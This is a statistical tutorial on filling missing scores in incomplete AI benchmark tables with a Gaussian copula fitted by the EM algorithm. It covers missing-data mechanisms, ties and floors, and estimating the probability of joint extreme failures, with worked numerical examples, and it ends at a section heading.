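# Gaussian copulas for incomplete AI benchmark tables: filling missing scores and estimating joint extremes

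## Incomplete score tables and joint capability profiles

A Gaussian copula describes the dependence between several quantities with one correlation matrix and lets each quantity keep its own distribution. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm can fit it to incomplete data by alternating between estimating what the missing values contribute and re-estimating the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 competition mathematics problems scored by the percentage solved. Tables of AI benchmark scores are incomplete because most models have scores on only a fraction of the benchmarks in use. A copula fitted to the available scores can estimate the missing ones, as well as the probability that a model does very badly on several benchmarks at once. The second use is contested because a standard objection to the Gaussian form is that it underestimates how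 often extremes occur together.

A score table has one row per AI model and one column per benchmark, and each cell holds the model's score if anyone has published it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built one from release posts, technical reports, model cards and leaderboards. By May 2026 it had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 4,493 of the 59,408 cells filled. They merged near-duplicate versions of the same model or benchmark, then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8 scored models. That left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which filled 23.3% of the cells. The fill rate depends partly on the chosen cutoffs. Requiring 16 models per benchmark would have left a 53-by-53 table that was nearly half full.

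Smola (2026) assembled several other tables in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, ranging from complete to almost empty. The complete one contains thousands of models' scores on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, all from one leaderboard. The tables that mix sources are incomplete.

| Score table | Models | Benchmarks | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects (Smola) | 5,452 | 57 | 100% |
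| MTEB, tasks for text-embedding models (Smola) | 263 | 56 | 77.3% |
| Nine pooled leaderboards (Smola) | 118 | 114 | 31.2% |
| Public scores, May 2026, filtered (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | 84 | 133 | 23.3% |
| Public scores, August 2026, same filter (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | 129 | 253 | 15.0% |
| Public scores, May 2026, unfiltered (Zeng and Papailiopoulos) | 188 | 316 | 7.6% |

No model in the pooled table has a score on every benchmark. Between the two filtered tables of public scores, made three months apart, the number of cells nearly tripled and the share of missing scores rose.

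### Why cells are empty

The most obvious reason score tables are incomplete is the cost of running evaluations. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared repository that covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, and estimates that rerunning only the evaluations already in it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That estimate excludes repeated runs, human graders and the expensive tests in which a model works for a long time with tools. The repository holds a little over 200,000 aggregate results for some 50 million possible pairs of model and benchmark, so running the remaining evaluations would be far too expensive.

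Release dates also affect which scores are missing. A benchmark released this year has scores for older models only if somebody goes back and runs them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, notes that overlap is especially small between benchmarks released far apart in time. Once nearly every new model scores close to the maximum on an old benchmark, the test no longer separates them, and developers switch to a harder one. The resulting table has a rough block pattern, with old models scored on old benchmarks, new models scored on new ones, and few scores connecting the two groups.

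Developers also choose which scores to publish. About four in five scores in the May 2026 table come from materials that model providers published, and the rest come from leaderboards and third-party aggregators. A provider's release post usually includes scores for a few competitors too, so it can fill a cell that a competitor left blank. Evaluations are concentrated on a few companies' models, with five companies accounting for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems in the repository of Batzner and colleagues.

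Reported scores can also be unreliable. Batzner and colleagues recall that LLaMA 65B had published MMLU scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 because the tests were run with different software.

### What a joint capability profile adds

A joint capability profile is the probability distribution of a model's scores on all benchmarks together, given the scores that are known. In the May 2026 table, an average model has 31 known scores, so its profile is a joint distribution over the other 102. This distribution includes how the unknown scores vary together, which 102 separate predictions would leave out even if each were accurate.

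Suppose a well-calibrated predictor gives a new model a 10% chance of a weak result, by some agreed definition, on each of three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics contest). If the results are independent, the chance of weak results on all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If one hidden cause, such as poor long reasoning, produces every weak result, the chance is one in ten. If a weak result on one benchmark always comes with adequate results on the other two, the chance is zero. The separate predictions and the expected number of weak results, 0.3, are the same in all three cases.

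Knowing only the probabilities *p* and *q* of two events restricts the probability of both to between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*). Someone worried that a new model might be unexpectedly good at both exploiting software flaws and working unsupervised needs the joint probability, which two separate forecasts don't determine. Prediction intervals for individual scores don't determine it either. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attach a 90% interval to each missing score, but if each score has a 5% chance of falling below its interval, the chance that two scores both do so could be anywhere from 0 to 5%.

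### Percentiles and correlations

What closes the gap is some measure of how benchmarks move together. The usual one is the Pearson correlation. To compute it for two benchmarks, take the *n* models with scores on both and express each score as its distance from that benchmark's average among these models, counted in standard deviations. If model *i* has the converted scores *u* and *v* on the two benchmarks, the correlation is the average product of the two:

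$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i v_i .$$

The standard deviations here divide by *n*. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 only when the scores lie on a rising straight line.

Scores on two benchmarks rarely have a linear relationship. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on one benchmark and 2, 5, 20 and 90 on a harder one. The models rank in the same order on both, but the Pearson correlation is 0.87. Spearman's rank correlation, the most common kind, replaces each score with its rank before applying the same formula, which gives 1 here. Epoch AI uses rank correlations because scores bunch up as a benchmark saturates. It finds a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks that have at least five models in common.

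That number depends on which models have scores. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with results spread over many years correlate highly almost automatically, because a 2019 model scores below a 2025 model on nearly everything. Among models released within a year of each other, the correlation can be much weaker. The pattern of empty cells therefore affects the correlations used to fill them.

A percentile is the share of models that score at or below a given value. A common convention is to divide a model's rank, counted from the lowest score, by *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of scored models. This keeps every percentile strictly between 0 and 1. With 20 scored models, the lowest has a percentile of 1/21, or 4.8%.

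### How little the filled cells pin down

A Gaussian copula for 133 benchmarks needs one correlation for each pair, or 133 × 132 / 2 = 8,778 correlations. The table has only 2,604 scores. Each score can inform many correlations, since a model with 31 scores contributes to 465 pairs. But if every model had 31 scores, the average pair would still share only about 4.5 models. Real scores cluster on popular benchmarks, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe 5 to 12 shared models as typical of the pairs they work with. By the standard approximation for normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.7 measured on eight models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.94.

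Complete data would not solve this problem. A correlation matrix computed from 84 models has rank at most 83, which implies that some weighted combinations of the 133 benchmarks never vary. This is an artefact of having fewer models than benchmarks, so any usable estimate needs a further assumption.

The natural assumption is that a few underlying abilities drive most of the scores. With two such factors, the correlation matrix depends on 133 × 2 − 1 = 265 free numbers instead of 8,778 (one is subtracted because rotating the factors changes nothing observable). In the largest fully observed blocks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos extracted from their table, two factors account for more than 90% of the variation. But these blocks are small, ranging from 42 models on 4 benchmarks to 6 models on 13. Six models can differ along at most five directions, so it is not very surprising that two account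 for most of the variation. Smola calls an earlier version of the same collection, with 83 models and 49 benchmarks, "estimation-limited", meaning that too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations well.

Extreme scores are even scarcer. The May 2026 table has 2,604 scores across 133 benchmarks, or about 20 models per benchmark, so an average benchmark has one model in its bottom 5%. If two benchmarks share eight models, the expected number in the bottom 5% of both is 0.4 even if the same models always come last on both, and 0.02 if the benchmarks are unrelated. Most pairs therefore contain no example of a joint extreme, and the probability a fitted model assigns to one comes mainly from the mathematical form chosen for the model. Factor structure makes the correlations easier to estimate, but it does not remove this problem, because correlations describe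 the bulk of the models, where the data are.

### Three kinds of missing score

Whether filled-in scores can stand in for the missing ones depends on why those scores are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, based on Donald Rubin's work from 1976.

Scores are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to any score, observed or missing. This happens, for example, when an evaluator can afford to run an expensive coding benchmark on only 30 of 100 models and picks the 30 at random. The 30 scores are then a small but unbiased sample of the scores all 100 models would get.

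Scores are missing at random when the gaps depend only on scores that are in the table. Suppose a leaderboard runs an expensive benchmark only on models that scored at least 60% on a cheap one, and publishes all the scores on the cheap one. The average score on the expensive benchmark then overestimates the average for all models. But among models with the same score on the cheap benchmark, selection gives no further information about their scores on the expensive one, so a method that uses the cheap benchmark's scores properly can correct the bias. It must still extrapolate below 60%, where no model has both scores to show how they are related.

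Scores are missing not at random when, even after accounting for the visible scores, whether a score is missing depends on its value. For example, a developer runs a new model on a safety benchmark, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the release post. Nothing in the table shows how bad the result was. If developers do this often (we discuss what evidence there is later), the missing scores are the low ones, which are the scores we need to learn about joint failures.

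Real tables probably mix all three. Ordinary EM assumes the middle case. Smola uses EM but calls this assumption unlikely, since a model's age, provider and popularity affect which benchmarks it is tested on. These factors do limited harm where the visible scores already reflect them, as a model's scores across benchmarks partly reflect its age. They do more harm if, of two models with the same visible scores, the more popular one is tested on more benchmarks and also does better on them.

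*Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) notes that naturally missing entries provide no ground truth, so imputed scores cannot be checked directly. Researchers therefore hide known scores and try to recover them. This is a sensible test, but every hidden score is one that somebody decided to publish, so the results may not carry over to scores that are actually missing.

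### Score tables and outcome tables

Much of the evidence about joint failure comes from outcome tables instead of score tables. An outcome table has one row per question and one column per AI model, and each cell records whether the model got that question right. Averaging a model's column over the questions of one benchmark gives a single cell of the score table. One of Smola's datasets exists in both forms. Its score table has 24,490 cells, for 395 models on 62 benchmarks, and its outcome table has more than 11 million because those benchmarks contain 28,659 questions. A few of the questions are graded with partial credit instead of right or wrong.

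*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) indexes each record by model, task and question. A cell of the score table is missing when the model has no recorded answer to any question in that task. Batzner and colleagues found that question-level records are harder to obtain than averages, which make up most published results.

In a score table, "joint extreme failure" means that one model scores very low on several benchmarks, and its probability is a share of models. In an outcome table, it means that every model in a pool misses the same question, and its probability is a share of questions, called the all-wrong rate. Neither probability can be calculated from the other. For example, two models that each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly have the same score whether they miss the same ten questions or entirely different ones, but the all-wrong rate is 10%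 in the first case and zero in the second. Correlations in a score table are between benchmarks across models, while those in an outcome table are between models across questions.

The outcome table's length is a great advantage for studying extremes. An event that affects 1% of thousands of questions still gives dozens of examples to count, while a score table with twenty models in a column gives none or one.

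## How a Gaussian copula separates score distributions from dependence

A joint distribution of benchmark scores combines two things: how the scores on each benchmark are spread out, and how a model's results on different benchmarks go together. In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that it is always possible to separate them. Let $F_j(x)$ be the distribution function of benchmark *j*, which gives the percentile of a score *x*. Let *F* be the joint distribution function, meaning the probability that a model scores at or below $x_1$ on the first benchmark, at or below $x_2$ on the second, and so on. By Sklar's theorem there is a function *C*, called the copula, such that

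$$F(x_1,\dots,x_d)=C\big(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_d(x_d)\big).$$

The copula takes one percentile per benchmark and returns the probability that a model is at or below all of them at once. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of a weak result on each of three benchmarks, *C*(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.001 if the results are independent and 0.1 if a single cause produces all of them. The converse of the theorem also holds, so any copula combined with any set of single-benchmark distributions gives a valid joint distribution. A researcher can therefore estimate the distributions and the copula separately.

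If every $F_j$ is continuous, only one copula $C$ fits the joint distribution. If many models share the same score, $F_j$ jumps at that score, and the joint distribution determines $C$ only at the percentiles that occur.

### From scores to normal scores

The Gaussian copula is the copula of a multivariate normal distribution. Its construction has three steps:

1. Convert each score to a percentile with the benchmark's own distribution function, $u_j = F_j(x_j)$.
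2. Convert each percentile to a normal score, $z_j = \Phi^{-1}(u_j)$. Here Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. A percentile of 50% becomes 0, and a percentile of 10% becomes −1.28.
3. Assume that a model's normal scores on all benchmarks together follow a multivariate normal distribution with means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation matrix *R*.

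Written as a formula, with $\Phi_R$ for the joint distribution function of that multivariate normal, the copula is

$$C_R(u_1,\dots,u_d)=\Phi_R\big(\Phi^{-1}(u_1),\dots,\Phi^{-1}(u_d)\big).$$

Zhao and Udell (2019), in *Missing Value Imputation for Mixed Data via Gaussian Copula*, note that for continuous data only one increasing function, $x_j = F_j^{-1}(\Phi(z_j))$, turns a standard normal variable $z_j$ into a variable with distribution $F_j$. The assumption about how benchmarks relate to each other therefore comes entirely from step 3, not from steps 1 and 2.

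In this example, most of the five invented models do well on benchmark A and badly on benchmark B. Each percentile is a model's rank divided by *n* + 1, here 6, because dividing by 5 would give the best model an infinite normal score.

| Model | Score on A | Percentile | Normal score | Score on B | Percentile | Normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 62 | 1/6 | −0.97 | 3 | 2/6 | −0.43 |
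| W | 88 | 2/6 | −0.43 | 1 | 1/6 | −0.97 |
| X | 93 | 3/6 | 0 | 4 | 3/6 | 0 |
| Y | 95 | 4/6 | 0.43 | 41 | 5/6 | 0.97 |
| Z | 97 | 5/6 | 0.97 | 9 | 4/6 | 0.43 |

To get the correlation, we multiply each model's two normal scores, add up the products to get 1.67, and divide by the sum of squares of either column, 2.24, which gives 0.74. The average product alone would be too low, because five normal scores computed this way have a variance of 0.45 instead of 1. The Pearson correlation of the raw scores is only 0.38, since model V's 62 and model Y's 41 dominate it.

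The copula uses the correlation to calculate joint probabilities. At a correlation of 0.74, the chance that a model is in the bottom tenth on both benchmarks is 5.1%, compared with 1% if the benchmarks were independent and 10% if they always ranked models identically.

Converting a normal score back to a benchmark score reverses the steps. Suppose a sixth model scores 62 on A and has no score on B. Its normal score on A is −0.97, so its expected normal score on B is 0.74 × −0.97 = −0.72. The normal distribution function converts −0.72 to a percentile of 24%. On B, this falls between the scores of 1 (17%) and 3 (33%), and interpolation gives about 1.8. This is the median of the predicted distribution, which generally differs from the mean because an increasing conversion preserves medians but not means.

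### Rescaling a benchmark leaves the correlations unchanged

Suppose someone replaces the scores *x* on a benchmark with *g*(*x*), where *g* is strictly increasing. A model scores at or below *g*(*x*) on the new scale exactly when it scored at or below *x* on the old one, so

$$P\big(g(X)\le g(x)\big)=P(X\le x)=F(x).$$

If *g* is increasing, every model keeps its percentile and therefore its normal score, so *R* stays the same. In the example, taking logarithms of all the scores on benchmark B would change the Pearson correlation but not the normal-score correlation of 0.74. If *g* is decreasing, as when a leaderboard switches from accuracy to error rate, the normal scores change sign, and so do that benchmark's correlations with the others.

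Using ranks is convenient because score tables mix scales. Most benchmarks report percentages, but some report ratings from head-to-head comparisons, which have no fixed maximum. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested several formulas for stretching out percentage scores near 0 and 100, including the logit, log(*s*/(100 − *s*)). They had to leave rating benchmarks such as Codeforces and Chatbot Arena untransformed and move scores of exactly 0 or 100 slightly inward to avoid infinite values, neither of which is necessary with ranks.

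The drawback is that the correlations ignore the size of the gaps between scores. Model V scored 26 points below the next model on benchmark A, but if it had scored only one point below, its normal score would still be −0.97 and *R* would be the same. The benchmark's own distribution still includes the gap, and we use that distribution to convert normal scores back to benchmark scores.

Ranks also magnify noise where scores are close together. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that rerunning the same test with identical prompts can shift a score by 1 to 3 points. If model Z had scored 94 on benchmark A instead of 97, it would have swapped places with model Y, and the correlation of normal scores would have risen from 0.74 to 0.87, while the Pearson correlation would have risen only from 0.38 to 0.40. In real score tables, typically few models have scores on both benchmarks, so a few such swaps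 can change an estimated correlation considerably.

### The shapes of benchmark scores

Fitting a multivariate normal distribution directly to the raw scores would be simpler, and it would be enough if those scores were roughly normal. They are not. Smola applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which compares the sorted scores in a column with what a normal sample of that size would look like. Its statistic, *W*, is close to 1 for normal data. After a correction for testing many columns at once, the results were:

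| Score table | Columns where the test rejects normality | Median *W* |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 57 of 57 | 0.84 |
| MTEB, tasks for text-embedding models | 56 of 56 | 0.89 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 60 of 114 | not given |

With more than 5,000 models per MMLU subject, the test would reject normality even for a trivial deviation, so the values of *W* are more informative than the number of rejections. Values of 0.84 and 0.89 indicate substantial deviations. The test rejects normality less often in the pooled table, but this is weak evidence of normality because the columns contain fewer scores, which gives the test less power.

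In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) studied twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard, covering 421 model configurations (a model run at several reasoning settings counts once per setting). Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when most scores are low and a few are much higher. It was 3.8 for CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, 1.5 for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, and 0.9 for τ³-Banking, which tests multi-step banking tasks. On all three, scores cluster near the minimum of zero. Two benchmarks without a floor at zero, one of them a rating from pairwise comparisons of professional work, had more symmetric distributions.

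A normal distribution fits such columns badly. Benchmark B in the example has a mean of 11.6 and a standard deviation of 14.9, and a normal distribution with those values would give 22% of models scores below zero. A copula avoids this because it converts normal values back to scores using the benchmark's own distribution, which contains no impossible scores.

Skewed scales can also hide dependence. Zhu extracted three underlying factors from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. With raw scores, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance. This rose to 94.5% with rank-based correlations and to 91.8% after a logit transformation. Since the logit doesn't use ranks, the similar rise suggests that the raw percentage scale hid part of what the benchmarks have in common. The exact percentages deserve less weight because Zhu's main criterion for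 the number of factors supported only one factor, not three.

The choice of scale matters much less for predicting single missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a median error of 4.66 points with percentiles and 4.62 with the logit. Smola keeps the plain Gaussian model despite the failed normality tests, because its prediction formula has the lowest average squared error of any linear formula, for any distribution with the same means and correlations. This argument doesn't extend to probabilities, such as the chance that two scores are both very low, because they depend on the whole shape of the distribution.

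### Ties, floors and ceilings

Many models can have exactly the same score. The smallest MMLU subjects have 100 questions, so only 101 accuracies are possible. Smola's table has 5,452 models, an average of about 54 per possible score.

A tied score determines only a range of normal scores. If 12 of 20 models score zero on a very hard benchmark, we know only that each of the 12 has a normal score below $\Phi^{-1}(12/21)$, or 0.18. Zhao and Udell treat such data as a hidden continuous variable cut at fixed points, so each observed value corresponds to an interval of normal scores. The interval is unbounded below for the lowest possible score and unbounded above for the highest.

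The simpler alternative is to give tied models their average rank. Here that is 6.5, which puts all 12 models at −0.50 and treats them as equally capable. They may differ a great deal in ability, but the benchmark is too hard to show it. Zhao and Udell illustrate the problem by drawing pairs of normal variables with a correlation of 0.8 and cutting both into categories at random points. The ordinary correlation of the categories often misses 0.8. Zhao and Udell also describe a survey variable, weeks worked in the past year, with 48 values, where 74% of people answered either 0 or 52. A benchmark with most models at the floor and a few near the ceiling would pose the same problem.

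Floors matter especially for joint extremes. When 12 of 20 models score zero on a benchmark, their scores don't show which of them are in the bottom 5%. A fitted Gaussian copula will still return a probability that a model is in the bottom 5% on both this benchmark and another, but that probability is extrapolated from the models above the floor, and later scores on the same benchmark could not confirm or refute it.

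### Scores beyond the observed range

Converting normal scores back to benchmark scores requires $F_j$ at every percentile, but a column of scores supplies it only between the lowest and highest observed scores. In the five-model example, the sixth model's normal score on benchmark B has a 90% range from −1.82 to 0.38, or from the 3rd to the 65th percentile. The upper end converts to a score of about 8.5. The lower end has no corresponding score in the table, because the worst of the five models is already at the 17th percentile. A common convention is to return the lowest observed score, 1, for everything below that percentile.

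With 20 models, the observed range covers percentiles from 4.8% to 95.2%, or normal scores from −1.67 to 1.67. Under the same convention, a filled-in score can never exceed the best score already in the column, which is a serious restriction for new AI models because they often set records. Zhu found that a model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. A researcher can extend the distribution by assuming a smooth curve that ends at 0 and 100, but the choice of curve determines the predicted extremes. Zhao and Udell prove that the estimated conversion approaches the true one as the number of scores grows, but only between the lowest and highest observed values.

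Their proof also requires scores to be missing completely at random. Selective reporting can distort the percentiles badly. Suppose 100 models take a safety test and the developers of the worst 40 withhold their results. The lowest published score then has a percentile of 1/61 and a normal score of −2.13, but among all 100 models it would rank 41st from the bottom, with a normal score of −0.24. A mediocre result therefore looks like an extreme failure, and the real failures are absent from the distribution.

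### Normal columns do not make a joint normal distribution

Converting to normal scores makes each column look normal, whatever the original data. Zhao and Udell point out that the conversion does not guarantee that the columns are *jointly* normal.

For example, suppose a model's normal score on one benchmark is *z*, and its normal score on a second benchmark is either *z* or −*z* with equal probability. Both columns follow the standard normal distribution, and their correlation is zero. A Gaussian copula with zero correlation gives a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of being in the bottom 5% on both. The actual chance is 2.5%, ten times as high, because half of the models in the bottom 5% on the first benchmark have the same normal score on the second. The correlation matrix does not capture this dependence. Other families of copulas can represent stronger dependence in the extremes.

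The published normality tests don't settle whether a Gaussian copula fits benchmark scores. Smola ran Mardia's tests, which check the skewness and tail heaviness of all columns jointly, and they rejected normality on MMLU and on the 133 MTEB models with complete scores. But Smola had not converted the columns to normal scores, so non-normal columns alone could have caused the rejections, even if the copula is Gaussian. Testing the copula itself would require converting each column to normal scores first and then testing for joint normality.

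### Answer probabilities and right-or-wrong outcomes on one scale

Because normal scores remove the original units, they can also connect data recorded in different formats. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use them on individual MMLU questions. Their main method is an item response model, which explains each answer by the AI model's ability and by properties of the question, such as its difficulty. This method assumes that each AI model has a single ability per subject. To check this assumption, they examine how the questions correlate across AI models, so each question is treated like a benchmark in a score table.

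The data came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and Stanford's HELM project. The leaderboard recorded the probability that each of about 6,480 models assigned to the correct option, while HELM recorded only whether the answers from about 79 models were right.

For the probabilities, Takayama and Shimizu rank the models on each question and convert (rank − ½)/*N* to a normal score, where *N* is the number of models. Tied models get their average rank. For the right-or-wrong outcomes, they assume that each answer is right when a hidden normal variable exceeds a threshold. The share of wrong answers determines the threshold. If 20 of 79 models get a question wrong, the threshold is $\Phi^{-1}(20.5/80)$, or −0.65.

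Two questions can produce four patterns: both right, both wrong, only the first right, or only the second right. Given the two thresholds, each correlation between the hidden variables implies a probability for each pattern. The correlation that best fits the observed counts is the tetrachoric correlation. To combine the sources, Takayama and Shimizu choose the correlation that best fits the normal scores and the pattern counts together. This requires the two sources to have the same underlying correlation for every pair of questions, an assumption they describe as unverified.

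A simulation shows why the assumption is doubtful. It generated answers from 100 models to 100 questions, all based on a single underlying ability. With exact probabilities, the first principal component explained 100% of the total variance, because every question ranks the models in the same order. With right-or-wrong outcomes from the same abilities, it explained about 49%, since chance affects each answer separately. When half of the models were represented by probabilities and the other half by outcomes, it explained 99%, so the probabilities almost completely determined the combined result. The same happened with the real MMLU data, where the combined correlations were nearly identical to those from the probabilities alone. The method puts both formats on one numerical scale, but correlations on that scale still depend on how much chance affects each measurement.

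The same applies to score tables, because a benchmark score is an average of many partly random outcomes. For a model that gets half the questions right, the standard error of the score is about 9 percentage points on a 30-question test and 1.3 points on MMLU's 1,534 professional law questions. Two short benchmarks that measure exactly the same ability will therefore have a correlation below 1 in *R*, and converting their scores to ranks does not remove the noise.

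## How EM fits the copula when scores are missing

If every model had a score on every benchmark, we could estimate the correlation matrix *R* by converting the scores to normal scores, multiplying each pair of columns and averaging the products over models. When 77% of the cells are empty, most of those products are missing. The EM algorithm, which Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin set out in general form in 1977, replaces each missing product with its expected value under the current estimate of *R*. It then re-estimates *R* from the completed averages and repeats both steps until *R* converges.

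### Why pairwise correlations can contradict each other

An obvious shortcut is to estimate each correlation from whichever models have both scores. But then different correlations come from different models, and together they may be impossible. Suppose benchmark 1 has a correlation of 0.9 with benchmark 2 among one group of models, and 0.9 with benchmark 3 among another. In any single population, the three correlations must satisfy

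$$r_{23}\ \ge\ r_{12}r_{13}-\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{13}^2)},$$

so benchmarks 2 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.62. If the eight models with scores on both happen to give 0.3, no joint distribution matches all three numbers. Anyone who puts them into the formulas anyway gets nonsense, such as a variance of −0.64 for the combination $z_2+z_3-1.8z_1$.

Chance errors of this size are common when each pair of benchmarks shares so few models, so a table with 8,778 pairs will almost certainly contain contradictions. A usable matrix must be positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted combination of the benchmarks has a negative variance.

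### One round of EM

When no scores are tied, Zhao and Udell fit the Gaussian copula with the following steps. For each model, let *O* be the benchmarks with known scores and *M* the benchmarks with missing scores. $R_{MO}$ is the block of *R* with rows in *M* and columns in *O*, and $z_O$ is the list of known normal scores.

1. Choose a starting matrix *R*.
2. E-step: for each model, compute the conditional mean and conditional covariance of its missing normal scores,

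$$\mu=R_{MO}R_{OO}^{-1}z_O,\qquad V=R_{MM}-R_{MO}R_{OO}^{-1}R_{OM}.$$

3. Still in the E-step, work out the expected product for every pair of benchmarks *j* and *k*. If the model has both scores, this is $z_jz_k$. If it has only *j*, it is $z_j\mu_k$. If it has neither, it is $\mu_j\mu_k+V_{jk}$, and the same formula with *j* = *k* gives the expected square of a missing score.
4. M-step: average the expected products over all models to get a matrix *G*.
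5. Rescale *G* to a correlation matrix, $R_{jk}=G_{jk}/\sqrt{G_{jj}G_{kk}}$.
6. Return to step 2 with the new *R*, and stop when it barely changes.

Averaging products is enough because the likelihood of a multivariate normal distribution depends on the data only through them. If *S* is the matrix of average products in a complete table, the log-likelihood per model is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\log\det R-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(R^{-1}S).$$

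The E-step replaces *S* with its expected value, *G*. If *R* could be any covariance matrix, setting it to *G* would maximize the expected log-likelihood. But normal scores must have variances of 1, and under that constraint the maximum has no closed form, so Zhao and Udell rescale *G* as an approximation. *Estimating Gaussian Copulas with Missing Data with and without Expert Knowledge* (Kertel and Pauly, 2022) rederives the algorithm and keeps this approximation.

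The quantity that EM increases is the log-likelihood of the known scores alone,

$$\ell(R)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i}\Big(\log\det R_{O_iO_i}+z_{O_i}^{\top}R_{O_iO_i}^{-1}z_{O_i}\Big)+\text{constant}.$$

*Probabilistic Missing Value Imputation for Mixed Categorical and Ordered Data* (2022) notes that, with an exact M-step, every round of EM raises the likelihood until the algorithm reaches a stationary point. The rescaling in step 5 slightly weakens this guarantee, and the stationary point may be a local peak instead of the highest one.

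EM cannot produce the contradictions described above. Each model's matrix of expected products is positive semidefinite, and both averaging and rescaling preserve this property.

### A worked fill

Suppose the current estimates are 0.8 for the correlation between benchmarks 1 and 2, 0.6 between 1 and 3, and 0.7 between 2 and 3. A model has normal scores of 1.0 on benchmark 1 and 0.5 on benchmark 2, and no score on benchmark 3. The weights on its known scores are

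$$R_{MO}R_{OO}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.111&0.611\end{pmatrix}.$$

Benchmark 1 gets little weight despite its correlation of 0.6 with benchmark 3, because benchmark 2 provides most of the same information. The conditional mean is 0.111 × 1.0 + 0.611 × 0.5 = 0.417. The conditional variance is 1 − (0.111 × 0.6 + 0.611 × 0.7) = 0.506, so the standard deviation is 0.711.

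A normal score of 0.417 is the 66th percentile. The 90% range is 0.417 ± 1.645 × 0.711, or −0.75 to 1.59, which runs from about the 23rd percentile to the 94th. This range is wide even though we know two scores with fairly high correlations. To fill in the missing score, we look up these percentiles in benchmark 3's own distribution.

(Anyone coding this from Zhao and Udell (2020), in *Matrix Completion with Quantified Uncertainty through Low Rank Gaussian Copula*, should know that the printed interval formula has the conditional variance where it needs the standard deviation. Taken literally, it would give a 90% range here that covers only 76%.)

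In the M-step, this model contributes 0.417 to the average product of benchmarks 1 and 3, and 0.208 to the average product of benchmarks 2 and 3. Its expected square on benchmark 3 is 0.417² + 0.506 = 0.679.

### What goes wrong without the conditional covariance

Filling the empty cells with conditional means and computing ordinary correlations from the completed table makes the benchmarks look more closely related than they are. This method leaves *V* out of the expected products, so the filled-in scores lie exactly where the known scores predict, with none of the scatter that real scores have.

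Suppose two benchmarks in a large table have a true correlation of 0.6. Every model has a score on benchmark 1, and a random half have one on benchmark 2. For the other half, we fill in $0.6z_1$. The average product of the two columns is still 0.6, but the average square on benchmark 2 has fallen from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68. The correlation of the completed table is therefore 0.6/√0.68 = 0.73. If we use 0.73 for the next round of fills and repeat the process, the estimate settles at 0.77. With 77% of benchmark 2 missing, it settles at 0.90.

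Adding the conditional variance, 1 − 0.36 = 0.64, to the square of each missing score's expected value brings the average square back to 1 and the correlation back to 0.6.

When a model lacks two scores, their conditional covariance matters as well. We can add a benchmark 4 to the worked example that has the same correlations with benchmarks 1 and 2 as benchmark 3 does, and a correlation of 0.8 with benchmark 3. Its conditional mean is also 0.417. The product of the two means is 0.17, but the expected product of the two scores is 0.48, because a model that does better than predicted on one benchmark probably does so on the other too.

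### Starting and stopping

Ding and Song (2016), in *EM algorithm in Gaussian copula with missing data*, start EM from estimates based on the complete rows. This is impossible in the pooled score table, where no model has a score on every benchmark. Pairwise correlations are another possible start, but they may not form a valid correlation matrix without repair. Kertel and Pauly start from the identity matrix, which treats all benchmarks as unrelated. This matrix is always valid, and the first round of EM moves the estimate away from it using the models with two or more scores.

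The two-benchmark example shows how fast this goes. If *m* is the share of models without a score on benchmark 2, each round gives

$$r_{\text{new}}=(1-m)\times0.6+m\times r_{\text{old}}.$$

With half the scores missing and a starting estimate of 0, the next estimates are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.525, and the error halves each round. It takes six rounds to come within 0.01 of the answer, and sixteen if 77% of the scores are missing.

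EM usually stops when the last change is small. In the guide to their *gcimpute* package, Zhao and Udell (2022) stop when the correlation matrix changes by less than 1% in a round, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They report that this usually takes fewer than 30 rounds, and it took six on eight questions from a survey of 2,538 people. But the remaining error can be larger than the last change. In the two-benchmark example with 77% missing, it is more than three times as large, so a run that starts from the identity matrix and stops early underestimates the correlation.

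Stopping early is still sometimes useful. Zhao and Udell warn that too strict a stopping rule can lead to overfitting, where the matrix starts to reflect chance patterns in the known scores. In the survey example, the likelihood was still rising after fifteen rounds, but the filled-in values had stopped getting more accurate after about four.

### Joint probabilities need random draws

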